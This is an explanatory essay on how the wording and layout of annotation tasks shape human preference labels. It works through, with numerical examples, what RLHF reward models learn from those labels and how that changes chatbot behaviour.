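Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" something or if it should "allow" it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites this finding and adds that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. In their experiment, the researchers kept the definitions the same and changed only the layout of the task. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to five layouts, and three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets in every layout.

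| Layout | Labels calling a tweet offensive | Labels calling a tweet hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Every tweet for hate speech, then every tweet for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Every tweet for offensive language, then every tweet for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

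People who saw both categories on one screen used each of them least. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or thought harder about the difference between the categories. In the last two layouts, people used a category less when it came in the second half of the task, perhaps because they were tired or bored. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. They tested the models on labels from all five layouts. Accuracy at detecting offensive language, with offensive and inoffensive tweets weighted equally, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. For hate speech it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Models did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on, though one would expect them to if each layout had taught a different idea of offensiveness. The models' predictions did differ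 from each other, with agreement scores between 0.68 and 0.90 for offensive language. But the researchers didn't collect a second set of labels with the same layout, so some of these differences may come from using different annotators.

In a follow-up, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same tweets to seven language models. They varied whether the model judged the two categories together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. When they repeated a task exactly, the median agreement between a model's labels, corrected for chance, was 0.91, but it fell to 0.76 when they changed the design. Even asking for confidence raised the share of tweets that models called offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

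The share of tweets given each label varied more across designs for the models, with a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points, than across layouts for the human annotators, with 2.7 to 3.3. The comparison is rough because the human and AI designs differed. Still, a developer who replaces annotators with an AI model can't assume that the design will stop mattering, even if the model does well on repeated runs.

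All these labels concern single tweets, so some of the shifts might cancel in a comparison. But layout can also affect comparisons. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test in which three language models compared two business models. The judgments of all three depended somewhat on which business model came first. Developers can balance out this effect by randomizing the order, but it is harder to balance out the effect of an earlier question, such as CoVal's request to mark unacceptable responses before ranking them.

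### What people would choose and what would make them happier

The evidence closest in form to preference labels comes from economics. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) described pairs of options to 2,699 people and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six.

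| People asked | Gave the same answer to both questions | Expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the money | Expected to be happier with the money but would choose more sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a Denver waiting room | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National sample of American adults | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

Over all the scenarios, the two answers matched 83% of the time. Nearly all the mismatches in the table were shifts towards money. If people had merely been wavering, more of them should have switched towards sleep. The same shift towards money appeared in all seven kinds of scenario that offered more money in exchange for something else, such as time with friends. People may make more mistakes when answering one of the questions than the other, but Benjamin and colleagues show that no fixed difference of this kind could explain the results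 across scenarios.

To check their method, they also asked students to choose between an apple and an orange. Excluding students who expected to be equally happy with either, only 5% answered the two questions differently, with no clear direction. People's answers to the two questions differ when an option offers more of one thing they value and less of another. Choosing between a blunt reply and a gentle one involves this trade-off, but annotators may care no more about it than about the choice of fruit, because the letter isn't theirs.

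The researchers also asked some people only one of the two questions. In these groups, the share choosing an option differed from the share expecting to be happier with it by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. This supports giving each annotator only one wording, but also shows that a real gap can remain.

A subtler change of wording also mattered a little. The Denver patients went against the option they thought would make them "more satisfied with life" in 11% of their choices. The figure was 17% for each of two questions about being happier. Economists often treat satisfaction and happiness as two measures of the same thing, much as AI developers treat "better" and "more helpful".

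### Personal and ethical preferences

Someone may reasonably take a better-paid job while expecting to be less happy in it. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes how Benjamin and the other researchers came to doubt that people always pursue happiness. In the students' answers, expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped predict it.

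The economist John Harsanyi drew a distinction in 1955 that gives another reason for honest answers to differ. A person's *personal* preferences are what they actually prefer, for whatever reasons move them, which may include concern for their family. Their *ethical* preferences are what they would prefer if they were impartial. Harsanyi proposed that people can find these by imagining an equal chance of being anyone the choice affects. A person who does this will rank each option x by its average value:

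W(x) = (u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)) / n

Here n is the number of people affected, u₁(x) is the value of the option to the first person, u₂(x) is its value to the second, and so on. Suppose 100 applicants will get the same kind of reply. The blunt reply is one point better than the gentle one for 60 of them and three points worse for the other 40, who find it crushing. The blunt reply's average advantage is (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100, or −0.6. One of the 60 could truthfully answer "blunt" when asked which reply they prefer and "gentle" when asked which would be best for everyone.

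Harsanyi's distinction therefore applies most directly to CoVal, which asked people for both kinds of ranking. It explains less about the choices in the economists' study, because wanting money more than happiness is still a personal preference. The evidence is mixed on whether duty draws people's choices away from their own happiness. When the Denver patients weighed a concert against a duty, 12% thought the duty would make them happier but chose the concert, while 7% thought the concert would make them happier but chose the duty. When students weighed a concert against a birthday, more of them gave up the option they expected to enjoy.

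On Harsanyi's account, Dana and Sam could have opposite tastes and still reach the same ethical preference, if they agreed on how strongly each applicant feels. If their ethical preferences differed, part of the disagreement would be about those feelings. Many economists have doubted that anyone can compare the strength of different people's feelings. Ordinary preference labels don't record that strength, so in the example the blunt reply would win by 60 to 40.

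### Survey research or content moderation

Much of this evidence comes from survey methods, and D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers should hold preference labelling to that field's standards. They argue that RLHF combines elements of survey research and content moderation. As in survey research, companies collect, filter and combine people's judgments. Those judgments then determine what a system will and won't say, much as content moderators decide what may appear on a platform.

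D'Alonzo and colleagues evaluate RLHF as survey research and find that it falls short in several ways. One is construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. This is doubtful when annotators understand "helpful" differently. Another is that the population is poorly defined. OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators, for example, were not a sample of any larger group. D'Alonzo and colleagues also criticize how companies combine and interpret the answers.

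Researchers who studied OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards concluded that companies don't disclose enough for anyone to judge whether a system reflects a range of values. They complain that the rules are buried in the system, where outsiders can't easily examine them. Social media companies have also kept their content moderation rules private. Röttger and colleagues mention that a whistleblower leaked 300 pages of Facebook's guidelines for moderators in 2021.

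Survey research and content moderation suggest different standards for labelling, much as Coyne's evidence and extension models do. A company that only wants annotators to apply its policy could reasonably say that it doesn't need a representative sample because it isn't running a survey, but it still has to explain why the public can't read the policy.

### Whether a much better response wins anyway

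A developer could accept all this and still think that the wording matters only for close comparisons, because a correct, complete reply should beat nonsense whether the question says "better", "prefer" or "more helpful".

Several of the experiments partly support this. In the study of rules and features, the two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the meals. This rose to about 63% for contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the people judging features disagreed with the rest. For forum comments, the material most like a chatbot's replies, only 3.5% of items differed significantly, no more than chance could produce. But with 20 people in each group, the test would usually miss a gap of less than about 30 percentage points on an item that divided opinion, so smaller shifts could be common.

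Reiter and colleagues found that the tweet itself accounted for 56 to 59% of the variation in the language models' labels. The average effects of task design accounted for less than 1%, although this figure excludes cases where a design pushed different models in opposite directions. Röttger and colleagues found low agreement among people without detailed guidelines, but they used only tweets that had already divided an earlier group of annotators, so their result is weak evidence about clear cases. They note that people can agree very often about clearly hateful and clearly harmless posts, even with minimal guidelines.

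The study of choice and happiness suggests otherwise. Most students said they would "definitely" or "probably" choose one option, so the mismatches don't seem to come mainly from people who hardly cared. Someone can be sure that more sleep would make them happier and also be sure that they would choose the money.

A change of wording can change which reply wins even when the two replies differ greatly. Suppose the blunt reply is three points more useful than the gentle one and two points less warm. If a question leads annotators to give usefulness 70% of the weight and warmth 30%, the blunt reply wins by 1.5 points, but if another question reverses the weights, it loses by 0.5. Making both differences ten times larger would not change the winner under either question. If the blunt reply were both more useful and warmer, it would win whatever the weights. So the developer is right about replies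 that are better in every way the question might bring to mind, but not about replies that are much better in one way and much worse in another.

It isn't clear how many training pairs have such an obvious winner. Developers often compare responses from the same model or similar ones, and Wu's choice-blindness study suggests many of Anthropic's early pairs were close.

The wording of the question can change what the reward model learns even when the same reply wins. If 80% of annotators choose the blunt reply under one wording and 65% under another, the gap between the two replies' scores falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

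## What the reward model learns under each reading

A reward model's scores depend on which response annotators clicked, but not on what they meant by the click, because that meaning is not an input to training.

### How clicks become a probability

Suppose a share p of annotators click A when they see the two replies to the cover letter, and the reward model forecasts a share q. Each click costs the model a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that click, so confident mistakes cost a lot. The average penalty, known as the cross-entropy, is

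−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

If 60% of annotators click A, the average penalty is 0.69 for a forecast of 50%, 0.67 for 60% and 0.98 for 90%. The average penalty is always lowest when the forecast q equals the share p of annotators who click A, because its slope, (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, is zero only at that point.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the forecast depends on the gap between the two scores, so the best gap is

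r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The gap between the two responses' scores is the log-odds of a click on A. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that one can learn only this gap from the labels, not the scores themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the loss doesn't measure whether a response is good in absolute terms. Two terrible responses can have the same gap as two excellent ones.

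*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines p as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. The word "prefers" goes beyond the data, which can show only how likely a member of this pool is to click A when asked this question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators answer under particular instructions and often under time pressure. The reward model's target is therefore the probability that an annotator from this pool picks A when asked this question under these conditions.

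Researchers usually make more specific assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a model in which each response has a real value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the biases follow a particular bell-shaped curve. Dana's click on B would then reflect her biased judgment of a value that is the same for everyone. That account fits a belief about accuracy better than it fits a taste for gentle replies. But the gap can be calculated without these assumptions, and it is 0.41 whether the 40% who clicked B were biased, had different tastes or were guessing.

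Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a related point about their delivery game. The loss is incomplete until a researcher assumes a formula for how people's values lead to their choices, and different formulas yield different values from the same clicks.

### When one set of scores has to fit many pairs

For a single pair, some score gap fits the annotators' choices exactly, unless they all choose the same response. With more responses, the gaps constrain one another. If A leads B by about 0.41 and B leads C by about 0.41, then A must lead C by about 0.81, which means about 69% of annotators should choose A over C, but real annotators may not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how choices can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because a different quality stands out in each comparison. If each win is 60 to 40, the best-fitting scores are all equal, even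 though none of the three comparisons is close to a tie.

The scores can also reverse a majority. Suppose the cover-letter example has a third reply, C, which is as gentle as B but rambling, so everyone prefers B to C. The 60% who like the blunt reply rank the three A, B, C. The other 40% dislike bluntness so much that they prefer even the rambling reply to A, and they rank the three B, C, A. If annotators judge each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, even though 60% of annotators choose A over B.

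This happens because, at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response must equal the actual one. A wins 60% of the time against each rival. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, which averages 70%, so B needs the higher score. Ranking options by their average win rate against the alternatives is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that reward models implicitly apply it when annotators differ in ways the data don't record. Halpern and colleagues prove this for an ideal case with unlimited labels and a model that can give each response any score.

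The result depends on which other responses are in the data. If the model that wrote the candidates often produces rambling replies, annotators will judge more pairs that include one, and B's lead over A will grow even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Halpern and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which a language model generates many near-copies of one answer.

A score gap gives the log-odds for a pair only if the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the pairs at once. The calculations below assume it does.

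### The same tastes and three different chatbots

Suppose again that 60% of people like the blunt reply more. If annotators click the reply they like, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If they all try to predict which reply the majority likes, and 90% get it right, the gap is ln 9, or 2.20. If half click the reply they like and half try to predict the majority's choice, 75% click the blunt reply and the gap is ln 3, or 1.10.

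The next step magnifies these differences. When developers train the chatbot, they usually reward it for high scores but penalize it for departing from the model they started with. If the chatbot chooses only between these two replies and was equally likely to give either at the start, training picks the share s of blunt replies that maximizes

s × gap − β × [s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s))]

The part in square brackets measures how far the chatbot has moved from an even split, and β sets how heavily developers penalize that. The maximum is where the odds of a blunt reply equal exp(gap/β). With β at 0.5, the results are:

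| What annotators do | Clicks on A | Score gap | Odds of a blunt reply after training | Share of replies that are gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the reply they like | 60% | 0.41 | 2.25 to 1 | 31% |
| Predict the majority, 90% correctly | 90% | 2.20 | 81 to 1 | 1% |
| Half do each | 75% | 1.10 | 9 to 1 | 10% |

People's tastes are the same in every row, but the 40% who like gentle replies would get a gentle reply almost a third of the time from the first chatbot and almost never from the second.

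With β at 1, the chatbot would give blunt replies exactly as often as annotators clicked them. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference. At 0.1, the 60% who click what they like would produce odds of about 58 to 1 in favor of their choice. Halpern and colleagues warn that, when the penalty is weak, slight errors in the scores can greatly change behavior. A developer who reads predictions as reports of liking has made a large error before this step.

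Researchers can't detect the mistake from the labels, because a pool in which 75% of people like the blunt reply would also produce the third row. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that comparisons of two responses can't identify the mix of annotator types behind them, and that researchers need rankings of at least three. Even rankings would only sort annotators by what they choose, not by whether they were reporting or predicting.

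Many developers also discard the evidence they do have. Halpern and colleagues note that developers commonly take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winner. All three rows then become a single label for A.

### Two questions in one dataset

A company may also combine answers to different questions. Suppose 60% of annotators click A when asked which reply they prefer, and 40% click it when asked which would be best for the world. The gap is 0.41 for the first question and −0.41 for the second. If the company pools equal numbers of answers to each, half the clicks are for A and the gap is zero.

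Annotators weren't evenly divided on either question, though a gap of zero would normally mean that they were. The gap also depends on how many answers the company bought to each question. If it bought twice as many answers to the first question, 53% of the clicks would be for A and the gap would be 0.13.

OpenAI avoided this in its CoVal data by storing the two rankings separately. Other mixtures are harder to notice. A company might ask "Which is more accurate?" about medical prompts and "Which do you prefer?" about casual conversation. Each prompt then has labels from only one question, so the two kinds of label don't cancel out, but a high score reflects judged accuracy for an answer about antibiotics and preference for a joke.

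Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar problem with annotators who write their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics and also tend to like detailed, technical answers. A reward model trained on their labels can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the experts' preferences, so it may give such answers high scores even when a patient asks about the same disease.

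### When the reward model is wrong

On every reading, a reward model is wrong if it forecasts the clicks incorrectly. Developers can detect this by holding some labels back from training and testing the model on them. But a model that forecasts every click correctly may still mislead developers, in a way that depends on the reading.

| Reading | A perfect forecast of clicks still misleads if... | Better information about the replies or their users... |
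|---|---|---|
| Belief report | annotators are wrong about the replies | corrects the belief |
| Self-report | annotators misdescribe their own preferences | may change the preference they report |
| Expression of approval | annotators click without approving | may change what they approve of |
| Prediction of others' judgments | annotators misjudge those people | makes the prediction more accurate |
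| Decision | annotators lacked the authority to decide, or meant a different rule from the one the model learned | may lead to a different decision |

The size of the gap is also easy to misread. When labels are beliefs about accuracy, a large gap means that most annotators spotted the difference, not that the difference matters. A misspelled name that everyone notices produces a larger gap than a dangerous dose that only a pharmacist would catch. When labels are self-reports, the gap reflects how many people like A more, not how much more they like it. When labels are predictions, it reflects how easy the majority's taste is to guess. If annotators were deciding by majority rule, the size shouldn't matter at all, and the 31% of replies from the first chatbot in the table above that are still gentle would go against the vote.

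Expressivism leaves the least room for calling a reward model's score wrong. On this view, if a developer says that a cruel joke's high score is mistaken, the developer and the annotators disagree in attitude, and more labels from the same pool would not settle the disagreement.

Suppose the company then lets annotators search the web. If they were answering "Which is more accurate?", perhaps 40% chose A before searching, because B sounded more thorough, and 90% choose it afterward. The gap moves from −0.41 to 2.20. Both sets of labels are still evidence about which answer is more accurate, but the new ones are better evidence, so the company should throw the old ones away.

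If the question was "Which do you prefer?", the share choosing A might fall from 60% to 45% after annotators learn that many applicants give up after a blunt reply. The reward gap would then move from 0.41 to −0.20. The old labels were true, and they still describe what people like before they know about the applicants. Whether to replace them depends on whether the company wants people's first reactions or their informed ones. A subjectivist who defines "better" as what people would like if they knew the facts has a reason to choose the informed reactions.

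The prediction reading gives the strangest result, because the reward gap grows as annotators get better at guessing what the majority prefers. Suppose the company shows annotators a survey in which 60% of users prefer blunt replies. Almost all the annotators can now name the majority's favorite, so perhaps 99% click A. The gap rises from 2.20 to 4.60 and, with β at 0.5, the odds of a blunt reply rise from 81:1 to about 9,800:1. Users' tastes haven't changed, but the chatbot now serves the other 40% even worse. If every annotator were right, no finite gap would fit the labels best, because a larger gap would always lower the penalty.

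A company that wants predictions can avoid this by asking annotators for a percentage instead of a winner. If they estimate that 60% of users would prefer A, the company can enter 0.6 as p in the cross-entropy, and the best gap is 0.41 again. The estimates would still contain errors, because people are often bad at predicting the preferences of those unlike themselves, but better knowledge of users would bring the gap closer to their actual tastes.

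### Whether prediction is all that matters

An engineer might take the deflationary view that a reward model is a forecasting tool, and that a good one predicts the choices of annotators outside its training data. On this view, if the model does that and people like the resulting chatbot, asking whether those choices reported beliefs or expressed approval adds nothing. A company can likewise forecast sales without a theory of what a purchase expresses.

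This is correct as an account of training. The derivation above has no term for what a label means, so two pools of annotators who make the same choices produce the same model. Developers can also measure forecasting accuracy, whereas annotators' intentions are hard to discover.

The advice to maximize accuracy doesn't tell the company how to handle conflicting labels, such as Dana's and Sam's. If the labels report beliefs, the company should look up the answer. If they report preferences, it should keep both labels. If they are predictions, it could ask some users, and if they are decisions, it needs a voting rule. These policies produce different sets of labels, so which reward model is most accurate depends on the policy the company chooses. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that developers must ask whether the answers are preferences at all before they ask how to combine them.

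How well a reward model predicts labels after conditions change depends on what the labels mean. Suppose two pools of labelers each choose A over B 60% of the time, one reporting its own preferences and the other predicting users' preferences. Their reward models are identical, and no test on held-out labels can tell them apart. Then both pools learn that 80% of users now prefer gentler replies, like B. The first pool has little reason to change its choices, but most of the second will switch to B. A reward model that gives A a 60% chance is still accurate for the first pool but badly wrong for the second.

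Collecting new labels, as a deflationist might propose, works when somebody notices the change and the company can afford to start again. But a company usually wants to use old labels in new conditions, such as a different country or a voice assistant, so it needs some idea of which labels will still apply. Labels about accuracy should still apply when the users change, unlike predictions about users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that ordinary reward models are poorly equipped for such "what if" questions, including how choices would change if people had a different objective, because they learn only which features went with which clicks.

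It also matters which clicks the reward model learns to forecast, since Balagopalan and colleagues' classifiers were worse at judging rule violations when trained on descriptions of features than on verdicts about whether a rule was broken. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy score "a proxy for a proxy" because developers train the model to classify preferences correctly, but their goal is a good chatbot.

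### Separate questions and recorded wording

The simplest remedy is to stop asking one question about everything and, as Coyne recommends, split annotation into separate dimensions.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a small dataset that works somewhat like this. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote evaluation criteria for each prompt, then independently compared the responses by those criteria. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid and then 15% because the labels conflicted, which left 3,725 comparisons. So the students sometimes disagreed even with written criteria and a shared field.

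Separate labels have to come together again before training, because the chatbot needs a single score to aim for. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, a weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is a response's score on one criterion, and each w is the weight the developer gives that criterion. The two questions above have gaps of 0.41 for "prefer" and −0.41 for "best for the world", so equal weights of one half give a combined gap of zero. The careless pool also produced zero, but here the developer chose the weights, can see what went into the result, and can change the weights without buying another label.

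This is possible only if someone recorded which question each label answered. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that many public datasets don't document their annotation criteria. A useful record would contain the exact question, the version of the instructions, whether annotators could call a tie, and whether the company checked their answers against gold labels. The last item matters because such checks reward annotators for predicting the gold label, whatever question they were asked. All of this would fit in a few extra columns at almost no cost, but nobody can reliably reconstruct it years later.

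### Putting the question into the model

Once the wording is on record, a developer can feed it to the reward model along with the prompt and the response. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A chosen over B, given the question) = 1/(1+exp(−(r(A, question)−r(B, question))))

A model of this kind can learn a gap of 0.41 for "Which do you prefer?" and −0.41 for "Which is best for the world?" from the same dataset without the two gaps cancelling out.

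*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) similarly argued that researchers should state the context of a preference explicitly instead of leaving the model to average over possible contexts. Several teams have since built reward models that take a written criterion as input. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles, such as favoring concise language without jargon, and trained a model to rank responses by a given principle. To test such models, they had four AI models rank responses by how well they followed a principle, and kept the rankings that two human annotators both accepted as valid. These labels are beliefs about what a principle implies, so a person who dislikes concise replies can judge which reply is more concise as accurately as anyone else.

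Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started from people's own words. They took written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators and used an AI model to extract about 1.2 million judgments, such as that a response was clear or that its code lacked comments. They kept only the roughly 100,000 that matched a judgment by every other annotator of the same response. They also removed "helpfulness", because annotators had used the word for overall quality and not for any particular principle. Their reward model receives one response and one principle, and its score is

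log P(Yes) − log P(No)

where "Yes" means that the response satisfies the principle. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number means something on its own. A score of 2.20 says that the model considers "Yes" nine times as likely as "No".

Changing the principle changed how well the model did. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, it chose the right response 76.3% of the time when the researchers picked a principle to suit each part of the test, and 70.9% when they always used "accuracy of information". Their own test of whether a model follows principles is less convincing, because a model could do well on it without being given the principle. The model scored 91.6% on the test's 487 items, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5% without the principle. That is a difference of about ten items, so on most of the test the response that satisfied the principle was also the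 one that looked better overall.

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test in *Judging in Latent Space*. Their reward model reads a rubric, which is a list of criteria, before it compares two responses. For 398 pairs, they had another AI model edit one criterion, once to paraphrase it and once to change its meaning so that it favored a particular response. Changing the meaning raised the reward model's log-odds for that response by an average of 4.58, enough to turn an even chance into about 99%. Paraphrasing moved the log-odds far less. A developer would want this result if the model is supposed to respond to a criterion's meaning rather than its wording.

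Human annotators might not react the same way. The reward model was trained on rubrics that an AI system generated for existing comparisons, and the dataset includes only the rubrics whose verdicts matched the existing labels. Such a rubric is a plausible guess at why somebody chose one response over another, not a record of what they were asked. To learn how people's answers differ when they are asked which response is "better" rather than which they "prefer", a model needs labels that people gave under each wording.

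Labels can also reflect something other than their stated criterion. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, found more factual errors in irrelevant responses. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) checks each pair by comparing the gap between the two responses on the criterion with the gap in their overall quality. It filters out a pair if one response is much more fluent but hardly any better on the criterion, because the label would mostly reflect fluency.

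The model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) infers the standard behind a few example comparisons, so it needs no written criterion. With more examples, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8%. In a test on moral dilemmas, the researchers reversed some of the examples, and the model's preferences shifted more nearly in proportion than those of an AI judge that writes out its verdicts. The method suits a company that has labels but has lost the instructions. However, the examples don't show what the annotators were doing, since ninety clicks on the blunt reply could come from people who like it or from people who expect others to.

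Hong and colleagues' model also gives a separate estimate of how much evidence it has. An ordinary reward model with a single label for A and no other data does best by forecasting A with certainty. Hong and colleagues penalize their model for moving away from the assumption that every share is equally likely. With that penalty at full strength, the best forecast from one label is two thirds, the same figure Dana should reach when estimating other people's tastes from one preference. A model like this could distinguish a pool known to be split from one that nobody has asked.

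Giving the reward model the question's wording handles differences of topic more easily than differences of speech act. If half the annotators answer "Which is better?" by reporting their own judgment and half by predicting the majority's, the model receives the same words for both. The developer would have to tell annotators which to do, or ask them afterwards which they did, and record the answer. Someone still has to decide which question the reward model should answer when it is used to train the chatbot.
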